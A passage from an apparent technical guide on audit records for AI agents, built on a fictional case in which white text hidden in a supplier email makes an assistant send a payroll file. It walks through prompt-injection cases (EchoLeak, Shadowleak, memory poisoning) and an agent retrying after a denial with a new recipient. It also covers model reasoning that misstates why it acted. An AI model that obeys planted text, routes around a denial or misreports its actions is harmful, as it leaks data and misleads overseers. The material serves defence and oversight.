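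Microsoft's audit log for Copilot covers part of this list. Besides the sensitivity label, it can record each resource's identifier, the kind of access (such as read or modify) and whether the access succeeded. The documented fields for a resource don't include a passage or a document version. If a supplier's 60-page contract contained one malicious sentence, the log would identify the contract, but an analyst would have to search it for the sentence, possibly after someone had edited it.

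*ConfusedPilot* (2024) describes how a link to a source can fail. A fake sales report stayed in Copilot's index after its owner deleted it. Copilot kept answering from the report and gave a dead link to it, so the reader could not find out who had planted the figures. Copilot may behave differently today, but any system that searches a stored index can serve text whose original no longer exists, so the record needs its own copy or hash of the passage.

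#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, shows why a log needs a separate field for origin. The security company Aim Security discovered that an outsider could make Copilot disclose internal data by sending an employee an email. Copilot retrieved the email while working on something else, followed the instructions in it, collected information from outside the email and placed it in a request that the attacker could observe. The employee only had to use Copilot in a way that led it to process the email, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis of the flaw. The instructions resembled ordinary business text, and the attacker had worded them so that Copilot's answer concealed their source.

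The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Such an email looks harmless in an access log because the employee is allowed to read her own mail, so "allow" is the correct access decision. Without a trust level, the record lists the attacker's message no differently from a note from her manager. A record built from the sources that the assistant cites would omit the message.

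The harness has to set the trust level from facts such as the sender's domain and the tool that returned the text. It must never copy the level from the text, because an attacker can write "source: Corrin finance department" in an email. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line of this kind defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have caught. Tying each returned text to the tool call that produced it prevented this.

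Companies now have better defences against such emails. Microsoft (2025) describes Spotlighting, which isolates untrusted text within the model's input. In July 2026 Microsoft began filtering incoming mail for prompt injection by default for customers with certain licences, and quarantining the clearest cases (Microsoft, 2026). Both measures also belong in the audit record, because Nair would want to know whether the harness had isolated the passage and which version of the mail filter had let it through.

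The company may not hold the log that investigators need most. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related attack, Shadowleak, on a ChatGPT research feature connected to a user's mailbox. The outgoing request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might record nothing. Investigators would then depend on the provider's records.

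### From retrieval to influence

"The assistant used this document" can have four meanings, and a log can establish only some of them.

A document is *retrieved* when a tool returns it, and *placed in the input* when the harness includes it in what the model receives. If the assistant's search had found five messages from Delmar, the tool's log would list all five, but the harness might have placed only the latest in the input because the others were too long or less relevant. A log can establish with certainty which messages the input contained, provided that the harness writes the entry from the finished input. If the entry comes from the search results, Nair may blame a message that the model never received.

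A document is *cited* when the answer refers to it. Anyone can check this against the stored output, but a citation is only text that the model wrote. The model can cite a document it did not use, or use one without citing it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw that let Copilot use a file without the file appearing in the audit event.

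A log can rule out a passage as an influence on the output if it never entered the input, but any passage that did enter remains a possible cause. Nair can investigate further in two ways. She can look for details that only one passage contains, such as the lookalike address, which is in the white text and first appears in the agent's calls eight seconds after the payroll request. She can also remove the passage and repeat her replays. If the agent opens the payroll file in eleven runs out of twenty with the white text and in none without it, she has strong evidence that the email influenced the agent, though the evidence is statistical because she cannot rerun Tuesday's actual decision.

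### Recording each move of an agent's state

A list of inputs explains one model call, but an instruction that an agent reads can also affect a decision hours later, through a summary or a memory entry. In November 2026 Shah and Kathrotia proposed that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the four places where an agent keeps it: the model's current input, the full transcript of the session, the memory that outlasts the session, and the environment, which includes files, mailboxes and websites.

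Their scheme covers eight kinds of transfer. Two of them, actions and delegation to sub-agents, resemble the tool calls and handovers that conventional logs are meant to capture, but the other six are easier to overlook.

| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Text from a tool enters the input | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash, and the tool call that returned it |
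| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool definitions and memories | Hashes of each, and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older turns | User's restrictions kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later sessions | Writer, source passages, their labels, and any check of the content |
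| Consolidation | The harness merges or rewrites memories | Source entries, authority of the result, and entries it replaced |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Snapshots of the environment, transcript and memory, the server's cache identifier, and effects that it could not undo |

#### What gets lost between steps

Compaction is necessary because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, but it can delete the user's instructions. Suppose Marta Lind had told the assistant that morning to send nothing outside the company without asking her. By the afternoon, the assistant might have only a summary that she was "working on supplier correspondence". Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark in which compaction kept an average of 17% of users' constraints and usually led to worse performance than no compaction. Extracting the constraints separately and attaching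 them to every later input preserved most of them.

If the harness extracts Lind's restriction before any outside text enters the input, Delmar's email cannot alter the list. After compaction, a simple program can check whether file names and other identifiers are still present. Checking a paraphrased restriction is harder and requires another model call, and the record should include that call's prompt and answer.

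Summaries are also hard to label for trust. If a summary takes the lowest trust level among its sources, one outside email makes the whole morning's conversation untrusted, but using the highest level would mean trusting the attacker's text as much as Lind's own words. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately, or replacing old tool results with placeholders.

Memory can carry the problem into other sessions. The identifiers in Corrin's shared memory would show that the assistant saved a new address for Delmar in Lind's session, but not whether Lind dictated the address or it came from an email. The write record therefore needs the source passage and its trust level. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a web agent read a single manipulated product page, stored its instructions and later recalled them on other websites. Merging memories can also remove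 the warning that came with a claim. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory systems and models, and storing an authority label with each memory prevented the resulting unauthorised actions.

The delay can be long. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief commits millions on an assistant's recommendation, having forgotten clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog weeks earlier. Investigators could connect the click to the recommendation only if the memory entry recorded its date and origin and the origin still existed. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to keep any turn that contributed to a memory for as long as it keeps the memory.

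#### The common record and its evidence

Every transfer would produce a record with the same six groups of fields:

1. The type of transfer, step, session and time, with a hash of the previous record, which helps to reveal later alterations.
2. The component that acted, the responsible person or organisation, and the permission in force, including how many times the agent has used an approval.
3. Identifiers, hashes and labels of the passages that went in.
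4. The same details for what came out, with pointers to the full text.
5. The checks that the harness ran, their results, and the user's restrictions still in force.
6. For actions and rollbacks, the snapshots involved and the server's cache identifier, or a flag if the provider hides it.

The third and fourth groups let an investigator work backwards from a harmful action. Nair could follow the passages in the action's input to a memory entry, then to the session that wrote the entry, and finally to an outside email.

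Shah and Kathrotia built a version in Python and measured it over 20,000 transfers. The median added time was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight types, and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The average record was 524 bytes. These figures exclude the stored texts and any checks by a model, which would add far more.

The main test used 240 multi-step tasks. Half were normal, and the other half contained six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each, including injected instructions with a forged origin, lost restrictions, and rollbacks that left the server's cache in place. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7% of the faulty runs. A trace in OpenTelemetry's format detected 23.3% but wrongly flagged 35% of the normal runs. The full transfer records detected 98.3% with no false alarms, and identified the step that caused the fault in the same percentage of faulty runs. Checks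 that needed no model detected 91.7%.

The researchers then removed groups of fields to see which mattered. Without the links between passages, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Without the permission and cache fields, it fell to 65%, and without the comparison of texts before and after a rewrite, it fell to 83.3%.

These results favour the proposal more than a live deployment might. The researchers chose the faults, injected them at the same points where their software writes records, and compared the software with baselines that by design lack some of the fields it records. Each kind of fault made up a sixth of the faulty runs, but in real agents one kind may occur constantly and another hardly ever. The researchers call for tests on production systems. The experiment still shows that the fields missing from the baselines can be decisive and that recording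 them adds little overhead. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that a company that cannot do everything at once start with actions and approvals, then add the origin of each passage, then rewrites, and finally rollback.

### The new layer of the supplier-email record

For Corrin, the most important entry records the model call that produced the request for the payroll file. It combines the context assembly with the model's answer. The model, Larch, is fictional, like the rest of the case.

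```json
{
  "record": "model_call",
  "time": "2026-09-15T16:31:10Z",
  "session": "s-20931",
  "step": 2,
  "requester": "marta.lind",
  "model_requested": "larch",
  "model_answered": "larch-2026-08-20",
  "temperature": 0.2,
  "system_prompt": {"template": "v41", "sha256": "9c1e..."},
  "tool_definitions": {"version": "v17", "sha256": "52ab..."},
  "input_filter": "none",
  "memory_entries": [],
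  "history": ["turn-1"],
  "passages": [
    {
      "id": "p-1", "document": "msg-7742", "version": "sha256:e07d...",
      "characters": "0-611", "returned_by": "call-1",
      "sensitivity": "internal", "access": "allow:svc-assist",
      "trust": "external", "visible_to_reader": true
    },
    {
      "id": "p-2", "document": "msg-7742", "version": "sha256:e07d...",
      "characters": "612-1040", "returned_by": "call-1",
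      "sensitivity": "internal", "access": "allow:svc-assist",
      "trust": "external", "visible_to_reader": false
    }
  ],
  "output": {"type": "tool_call", "id": "call-2", "text": "store/out-88213"}
}
```

The entry separates the visible message from the white text, which Corrin's mail tool can do only if it keeps the email's formatting. Many tools convert messages to plain text before passing them to a model, which makes the white text look like the rest. Nair would then find the attacker's instructions in the input and might wonder why Lind had ignored them. The original formatting shows that Lind could not have seen them.

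The empty list of memory entries shows that no earlier session contributed to the decision through memory, so Nair can concentrate on Lind's request, the standing instructions and the email. If the field were missing, she would have to search weeks of stored memories for another cause.

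## Recording what the agent did: tool calls, policy decisions and approvals

The record of the model call at 16:31:10 ends with a request to open the payroll file. The request was only text, and it had no effect until Corrin's filter allowed it and the file tool ran. To find out what the agent did, Priya Nair has to follow each tool call from the model's request to its effect on another system.

### Five stages of one action

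An action can pass through five stages:

1. *Proposed*: the model's output contains a tool call.
2. *Evaluated*: a filter checks the call against its rules.
3. *Approved or denied*: the filter settles the matter itself or leaves it to a person.
4. *Executed*: the tool runs.
5. *Confirmed*: the target system, such as a mail gateway or a database, records the effect in its own log.

The log entry for each stage needs its own timestamp and identifier, plus the identifier of the tool call it belongs to. Different components write these entries, and an action can stop after any stage.

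If the log reduces all this to "send_email, success, 16:33:42", Nair can't tell what succeeded. "Success" might mean that the filter allowed the call, that the tool ran without an error, or that the recipient's server accepted the message. Some mail tools report success as soon as they queue a message, which may still bounce an hour later. A logged failure can mislead her too. If the connection breaks just after the server has sent the message, the tool reports an error even though the file has left. In Corrin's case, the single line would also omit that the filter held the call for more than two minutes and that a person released it.

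Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for an agent platform, describes separate events for the decision to allow a tool and the tool's execution. The key fields it lists for both events include the user and the tool, but no shared identifier for the call. If Marta Lind's agent sent two emails in the same second, an investigator might have to guess which decision belonged to which email. The execution event also appears only after the tool returns, so a crash during a call could leave no trace of an email that went out. Writing a short entry before the tool starts would leave a trace even if the call crashed.

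The last stage needs a log that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a teaching case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. At 10:02:11 an authorization server records that a user approved one recipient and one attachment, identified by its hash. The agent logs its call at 10:02:14. A second later the mail gateway logs the delivery, with a hash it computed itself from the attachment. Because the recipient and the hash match in three separately written records, an auditor can conclude that this email complied with the firm's policy.

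Similarly, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a record that calls a result "verified" should identify who verified it, on what evidence, and how independent they were of the agent. Corrin's entry should therefore read "confirmed by mail gateway", and the field should stay empty if the only evidence is the tool's own report.

### The fields of a tool call

The second attempt to send the payroll file is the fourth tool call in Lind's session. Its record needs these fields:

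| Field | Definition | Value for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | The function that ran, and which release of it | send_email 2.8 |
| Arguments | The values that the model supplied | Recipient, subject, text, attachment |
| Target | The actual system or object affected | One mailbox at delmer.example |
| Credential scope | What the credential permitted at that moment | Send mail to any address |
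| Result | What the tool returned | Accepted for delivery |
| Error | Error code and message, or an explicit "none" | None |
| Side effect | What changed outside the agent | Payroll file left the company |
| Cause | The step that produced the call | Model call 4 |

A tool's version matters because its code can change while its description stays the same. Surapani and colleagues call this "implementation drift" and warn that an audit trail may then misrepresent what happened. They want each tool tied to a version, a hash of its description and the registry it came from.

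Without the arguments, Corrin's two attempts look almost identical, since both are calls to send_email by the same agent in the same session. Yet Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in the current IETF draft on agent authentication include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. Solace keeps arguments out of its audit records to protect personal data. The aim is reasonable, but Nair could not tell from such records that the agent had changed the address after a denial.

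The target of a tool call can differ from its arguments. If a model calls a tool to send a message to "finance-all", the argument is one name, but the target may be three hundred people. The tool should record the target after resolving the name.

Side effects are the hardest field to fill because only the affected system can report what actually changed. A record should store these observed effects separately from any expected effects the tool declared in advance, because a mismatch may be the first sign of a faulty or malicious tool.

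### The fields of a policy decision

Corrin's filter has a rule engine that decides what to do with a tool call and a gateway in front of the tools that blocks, holds or releases it. The record should identify both, since a correct decision has no effect if the gateway does not carry it out.

| Field | First attempt, 16:31:18 | Second attempt, 16:31:25 |
|---|---|---|
| Component that decided | Rule engine 3.2 | Rule engine 3.2, then Owen Pryce |
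| Component that enforced | Tool gateway: blocked | Tool gateway: held, then released |
| Rule and policy version | webmail-attachments, policy 58 | new-recipient-attachments, policy 58 |
| Inputs considered | Recipient's domain; attachment present | Recipient's domain; past recipients; attachment present |
| Score and threshold | None | None |
| Outcome | Deny | Hold for approval |
| Obligations | None | Ask a finance manager; release this message only |

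An obligation is an action the enforcing component must take as part of the decision, such as asking a manager or removing an attachment. The record should show whether the component took that action.

Most of what went wrong happened because the rule engine's inputs did not include the contents of the file, the outside email that had entered the model's input, or the denial seven seconds earlier. Nair can see from this row alone that the filter treated the second attempt as an ordinary message to a new supplier contact.

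Surapani and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical attack on a filter that has more information. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary data to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and then send an email. The filter denies both calls because the user delegated only calendar reading and because the calls derive from untrusted content. It does not need to detect that the text is an attack. The filter records the matched rule, the redacted arguments, the untrusted sources and the outcome, and the user can contest the denial.

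The information available to a filter depends on where it runs. A check inside the email tool has access to the recipient but not the calendar invitation. A gateway at the mail service may have only a valid token and an outside address, so it would have to block all such mail or let this message through. A check in the software that runs the agent can access the whole task, but it misses calls that take another route. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

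*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues instead that one component should decide with full context, while the others only enforce the decision and add to a shared record whether they carried out their part. If the firewall, the identity provider, the device check and the data filter each decide on partial information, all four may allow an action that the user never had the authority to delegate. A single decision would also be easier to audit. However, most companies already have several systems that can refuse a call, and a mail server will probably keep its own rules whatever the central component decides. In that case, the record should hold one decision entry per component, all linked to the same call.

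Some filters estimate risk instead of applying a yes-or-no rule. To make a logged score of 62 interpretable, the record must also include the threshold for holding or denying a call and the version of the scoring software. Surapani and colleagues would base the score on the action, the resource, the influence of untrusted content, the state of the delegation chain and any unusual behaviour. They also warn that a score must not replace fixed prohibitions. If a low score could override Corrin's webmail rule, the record would have to show whenever this happened.

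An audit record needs outcomes beyond "allow", "deny" and "hold", because a filter may lack the information to decide. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an unknown field, a missing observation or an outdated version blocks the action and produces "indeterminate" or "reauthorize" with a reason code. Logging such a case as a plain denial would suggest that the agent had broken a rule, when the filter may only have lost contact with a database.

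### Recording a human approval

"Approved by owen.pryce" is accurate and tells Nair very little. She also needs to know what he was approving, what he could see, and how long he looked at it. The record of the second attempt could contain all of this:

```json
{
  "call": "call-4",
  "session": "s-20931",
  "caused_by": "model-call-4",
  "previous_attempt": "call-3",
  "tool": {"name": "send_email", "version": "2.8"},
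  "arguments": {
    "to": "accounts@delmer.example",
    "attachment": "payroll-september.xlsx",
    "attachment_sha256": "7be4..."
  },
  "stages": [
    {"stage": "proposed", "id": "ev-901",
     "time": "2026-09-15T16:31:25.104Z", "writer": "harness"},
    {"stage": "evaluated", "id": "ev-902", "outcome": "hold",
     "time": "2026-09-15T16:31:25.131Z", "writer": "rule-engine"},
    {"stage": "approved", "id": "ev-907", "by": "owen.pryce",
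     "time": "2026-09-15T16:33:40.412Z", "writer": "approval-service"},
    {"stage": "executed", "id": "ev-908", "result": "accepted",
     "time": "2026-09-15T16:33:42.020Z", "writer": "mail-tool"},
    {"stage": "confirmed", "id": "gw-5530", "result": "delivered",
     "time": "2026-09-15T16:33:43.377Z", "writer": "mail-gateway"}
  ],
  "approval": {
    "screen_version": "mobile-12",
    "shown": ["recipient", "file name"],
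    "screen_opened": "2026-09-15T16:33:34Z",
    "covers": {"to": "accounts@delmer.example",
               "attachment_sha256": "7be4..."}
  }
}
```

The call waited 2 minutes and 15 seconds for an answer, but Pryce had the screen open for only about six seconds. The longer time includes when his phone was in his pocket, so only the shorter one is evidence of his attention. Six seconds would be enough for a routine delivery note to a familiar customer, but it looks short for a payroll file going to a new address. It doesn't show what he read or understood, and a pattern would be better evidence. If Pryce approves forty requests a week in about six seconds each, Corrin's approval step is probably not working as a check.

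The list of what the screen displayed matters just as much when Corrin divides responsibility. Pryce could not have weighed the earlier denial because nobody showed it to him. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" does not show people what authority they are granting. Their approval screen would show the operation, its target and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request, and the limits of the delegated task. It would also offer choices besides yes and no, such as approving once or editing the arguments. They would use these screens only for important actions, because people who see too many start to approve mechanically.

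An approval must also cover a specific action. In Zhao's case, a second email goes to a press address after a user confirms it in the agent's chat window. The gateway logs the delivery, but the authorization server has no matching permission. The firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, so the email violates the policy if the server's log is complete. The chat record proves only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. Under the current IETF draft, such confirmations are also insufficient by themselves.

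Corrin's "covers" field has the same purpose. If the agent swapped the attachment after Pryce had approved it, the hash would no longer match and the gateway could refuse to send the message. Tying the approval to a hash prevents one hurried approval from authorizing the next message, but it would not have prevented Tuesday's leak, because Pryce approved exactly the message the attacker wanted.

Some held calls never get an answer. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example of a rule that asks the user before an agent writes to a file larger than 10 MB, and denies the call if the user doesn't answer within 30 seconds. Under that limit, Corrin's second attempt would have expired long before Pryce saw it, as would most legitimate requests to a manager who is away from his desk. Whatever limit a company chooses, the record should show whether a person denied the call or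 it timed out.

### Two published record designs

*Clawed and Dangerous* reviews 50 papers on the security of agents and includes a sample audit entry for one tool call. An agent reads a configuration file in a programming project to find out which testing software the project uses. Chen and colleagues arrange the entry in blocks:

- The session block identifies the user, the model and the version of the agent platform.
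- The plan block contains the plan and step identifiers, a description of the step, a hash of the user's intent, and the number of times the plan has changed since the user approved it (here zero).
- The tool block has the server, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, and the arguments both in full and as a hash.
- A block on permissions records that the call was within its scope and that 2,847 seconds remained before the permission expired.
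- The data-flow block labels the input as trusted, labels the output, and records which later step received it.
- The policy block has the name and version of the policy, the decision "allow", and a hash of the context in which the filter decided.
- The outcome block reports success after 12 milliseconds, the size and hash of the output, and no side effects.

The data-flow block is the most valuable part for a case like Corrin's because it connects the reading of a file to the step that used its contents. A plain list of tool calls cannot show that connection. In the attack that opens the paper, an agent reads a developer's credentials and sends them out, but every call in the logs looks legitimate.

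The entry's single timestamp is a weakness, as the paper's sample memory entry shows. The agent created that memory from the same file read. The memory entry is dated 14:22:08, but the tool call that supposedly produced it is dated 14:22:09.142, so the memory predates the read even allowing for the 12 milliseconds the call took. The paper calls its samples illustrative and warns against deploying them, so this is probably an oversight. In a real investigation, the same contradiction could come from two clocks that disagree or from a timestamp that records when the log was written instead of when the call happened. Separate timestamps for each stage would help investigators tell these causes apart.

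The accompanying explanation recommends hashing arguments instead of logging them in full, but the sample does both. Nair needs the full arguments to search for domains that resemble Delmar's, which she could not do with hashes.

Surapani and colleagues list fields instead of giving a sample. The list covers the intent behind the call, the authorization context, the inputs with sensitive parts redacted, the outputs, the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call, the policy decision (including the risk score, matched rule and approval status), and links to the sources that led to the call.

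| Part of the record | Chen and colleagues' sample | Surapani and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One timestamp and a duration | Validity period of the permission; no times for the stages |
| Tool version | Absent | Absent from the list, though required elsewhere in the paper |
| Arguments | In full and as a hash | Included, with redactions |
| Side effects | One field | Absent |
| Deciding and enforcing components | Policy name only | Outcome at the enforcement point |
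| Policy version | Included | Absent from the list |
| Risk score | Absent | Included, without a threshold |
| Human approval | Absent | Status only |
| Delegation chain | User, agent and permission | Full chain at the time of the call |
| Cause of the call | Plan step and data labels | Links between sources and actions |

Corrin could take the structure from the sample and add the delegation chain and approval status from the list. It would still have to add the two details that matter most for the second attempt: what Pryce saw and which earlier call the agent was retrying. Neither paper tests its design on real incidents, and Chen and colleagues report that none of the ten security benchmarks they reviewed measures whether an audit record has the right fields. The comparison therefore relies more on reasoning about cases than on measurements.

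### Hard cases

#### A denied action that nobody logged

If the tool writes the only log, a denied call leaves no entry, because the tool never ran. So the component that denies the call must log the denial. The receipts in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* cover rejected operations as well as accepted ones, and Surapani and colleagues include the logging of blocked attempts in a proposed test for agents. Detection rules like the one that alerted Nair depend on these entries.

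Log settings can remove entries without changing what the agent is allowed to do. Solace logs denials as warnings but logs decisions to allow a tool call at the "debug" level, which companies often switch off in normal operation. The log would then show denials and tool executions, but not the decisions that allowed those executions. If an administrator switches off audit logging, Solace still enforces its access rules but doesn't record the decisions. It does log a message that audit logging is disabled, which security teams would benefit from monitoring.

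#### A filter that only observes

Companies often run a new filter in observe-only mode first, where it evaluates calls without blocking them. If Corrin's webmail rule had been in this mode on Tuesday, the rule engine would have written "deny" at 16:31:18, but the payroll file would still have gone to the webmail account. An analyst reading "deny" would wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

To prevent this, the record needs one field for the decision and another for what the enforcing component did, such as "decision: deny; mode: observe; enforcement: released". Every entry should also include the mode, because an administrator may change it between calls. The enforcing component should write the enforcement field itself, as in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, because the rule engine may have no record of whether its decision was carried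 out.

#### A retry with changed arguments

When a connection breaks, software often repeats the failed call with the same arguments. An agent can also change the recipient, the file or the tool and try again. The record should give each attempt its own identifier, refer to the previous attempt, and state which arguments changed. In Corrin's case, the recipient's address changed and the attachment's hash stayed the same.

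Linking attempts is easy when the agent uses the same tool twice. It is harder when the agent uploads the file to a shared folder after a denied email, because the two calls may share no argument except the file. The Five-Plane paper describes a related problem, "approval evasion", in which a rule that requires approval for sending outside email does not apply when the agent gets the same result another way. It proposes tying the requirement to a capability, such as moving data out of the company, instead of to a named action.

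The rule that triggers an approval should be broad enough to catch new routes, even though the approval a person then gives should be narrow, like Zhao's permission for one recipient and one attachment.

#### Many actions inside one tool call

Some agents have a tool that runs code. Suppose Corrin's assistant writes a short program that opens sixty invoices, changes a bank account number in each and emails them to customers. The agent's log may show only one call to run_code with the result "success", and the filter may have evaluated only that call.

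Storing the program helps, but the program's effects depend on the data it found when it ran, so Corrin also needs to observe it from outside. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, can record files, network connections and new processes. Surapani and colleagues note that logs from this boundary cannot show whether an email or a file transfer was part of the user's task. The mail gateway and the invoice system can supply the missing detail if the program includes the original call's identifier in each request. Nair would then see one parent record with 180 smaller records beneath it, for sixty files opened, sixty files changed and sixty emails sent.

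*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes three such observers for an agent that investigates database failures. One sits between the agent and its tools, another logs commands in the shell (the program that runs typed commands), and a third monitors files for changes. Together they could still miss a network message sent by a Python program that the agent starts from the shell, because the shell log may record only the command that started the program, and sending the message changes no file.

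If Corrin cannot observe what a program does, it can block the program's access to the network and to live business data. The agent would then have to send each email through the ordinary tool, where the filter can check it separately.

### Why a model's stated reason is not proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Before opening the payroll file, Corrin's model might have written, "The September figures are needed to complete the supplier summary." This reasoning is another output of the model, so an investigator can't assume it explains the action.

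The model generates each piece of its written reasoning with the same kind of calculation it uses for the tool call, and the text does not contain that calculation. The reasoning can affect what follows because the model reads it before generating the next words. However, it can omit something that influenced the model or give a plausible reason that played no part. An attacker might also shape the reasoning, much as the EchoLeak email shaped Copilot's answer in 2025.

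Comparing the agent's account with independent records can expose some false statements. In the design described in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, the agent writes down its plans, steps, reasons and conclusion. After the session, separate software compares this account with the three observers' records and computes a fidelity score, which the agent cannot write itself. If the agent claims to have checked a server log but no observer recorded the check, the claim is doubtful. The observers have no comparable record for checking a stated reason, such as "I checked the log because the memory usage looked unusual". A high score would therefore support the agent's account of what it did, but not of why.

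Surapani and colleagues describe a similar limit in cryptography. A signature can prove that a key authorised a task, but not that the person intended the action the agent later chose. They also cite a survey of reward hacking, in which agents satisfy the objective their developers measured while defeating the one the developers meant. An agent's apparent goal is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check of its authority. Their checklist for companies includes checking whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intent.

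Neither paper's argument establishes how often stated reasons are false, and a stated reason may be true. If Corrin's model had written "the email asks me to find the newest payroll file", Nair would have found the white text within minutes. She could then have tested the lead with replays.

This is a good argument for logging visible reasoning where the model provides it. The argument against logging it is that reasoning can repeat personal data from the input, and an auditor does not need it to decide whether a call was permitted. The receipts in the runtime-authorization design leave out private reasoning, and an independent program can still reconstruct each decision from the other fields. Corrin could keep the reasoning in a separate store with stricter access and refer to it from the audit record.

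The record should label the text by its origin, for example "reason stated by model, unverified". The sample entry from Chen and colleagues has no such label. It presents the step's description, "Read pyproject.toml to check test framework configuration", as the same kind of fact as the user's identifier and the policy version. The tool's log can confirm that the agent read the file, but if a model wrote the description, the stated purpose is the model's own account.

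## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

Priya Nair's last question on Wednesday morning was whether anything was missing from the record and whether someone could have altered it overnight. A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since a program wrote it, and *completeness* if the program wrote down every event it should have. Cryptography can protect integrity well. Completeness is harder to establish because a missing entry looks the same as an event that never happened, so Nair can usually find a gap only by comparing the record with another one.

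### Five places to collect records

Corrin can collect records of its assistant's activity at five points.

| Collection point | What it can record | What it misses | What it could hold for Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Input and output of every model call, and the model that answered | Whether a tool ran; the person behind the request, unless the application passes on an identifier | The white text, and the model's four requests for tools |
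| Application or agent framework | Requester, session, retrieved sources, tool calls, approvals | Actions that bypass the framework; its own faults | Marta Lind's request and most of the steps after it |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, with the policy decision | Calls that take another route; the text that led to a call | The denial at 16:31:18 and the hold at 16:31:25 |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made on one machine | The purpose of an action; its effects on other machines | The connection from the agent's server to the mail server |
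| Target service | The change that actually took place | The reason for it; the person behind a shared account | Delivery to delmer.example at 16:33:43 |

The application's log covers most of what Nair needs, so a company that can keep only one log should normally keep that one. The harness writes this log, though, so a faulty or hijacked harness can leave out its own errors. The mail gateway's log is much less detailed, but an attacker who takes over the harness cannot delete the gateway's entry for the delivery unless both systems share an administrator account.

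Two logs are better evidence than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose the harness and the mail gateway each lose one entry in a hundred at random. If the losses are unrelated, both logs will miss about one email in 10,000. If the losses happen in a forwarder that carries both logs, they will miss the same emails, and the second log adds almost nothing. Corrin should therefore check that the two logs come from different software, use different credentials and reach storage by different routes.

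The comparison has to run in both directions. Zhao borrows financial auditing's distinction between occurrence (recorded events happened) and completeness (every event has a record). Nair would test occurrence by checking that each email in the agent's log also appears in the gateway's log, and completeness by checking that each delivery in the gateway's log also appears in the agent's.

### What a second record can settle

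In Zhao's constructed case, the firm's agent keeps a signed log that passes every cryptographic check and lists three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that it does not log, the agent's log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor cannot yet decide whether the extra email broke the firm's policy. A field in the gateway's log that identified the sending program would help. Corrin would need the same field because several programs could use svc-assist.

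A single log cannot show whether it is complete, however carefully it is examined. Suppose an agent needs approval for every email it sends. In one version of a month, it sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so any procedure that reads only the log must reach the same conclusion about both. Concluding that every email had approval would be wrong in the second version, and concluding that the agent broke the rule would be wrong in the first. The only sound conclusion is that the log alone is not enough to determine whether the agent followed the rule.

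Disproving a claim is therefore easier than proving it. One unapproved email refutes "a person approves every external email", if the log of approvals is complete for the period. To support the claim, the auditor needs an independent record in which any exception would have appeared. Zhao proves these results under assumptions that may fail in practice, including that the independent record is accurate and that the agent's log never contains invented actions.

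*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether omissions and inventions in a harness's record can be detected. The researchers ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks inside a sandbox that kept its own ledger of the messages between harness and model. They then removed, rewrote or invented one item in each of a set of copies of the harnesses' records. A program compared each record with the ledger in both directions, without access to the original record. In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed every rule before the records existed, the program detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copy of every call also matched the ledger exactly.

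Reading the record without the ledger was a much less reliable way to detect alterations. The best-performing of three language models flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that were supported by something other than the agent's own words. A model that summarises logs for an analyst may therefore present the agent's own account as independently confirmed.

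The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, these rejections and those of calls with invalid arguments left gaps in 19 records, although each record looked orderly. Across all harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, so the fault may be uncommon elsewhere.

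The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and ran on machines the researchers controlled. At Corrin the relevant events are spread over a model provider, a file store and a mail gateway, so a comparison would probably produce more false alarms from late or differently named entries. The results are still a strong reason to pay for a modest second record before buying better tools for reading the first.

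### Monitoring at the operating system

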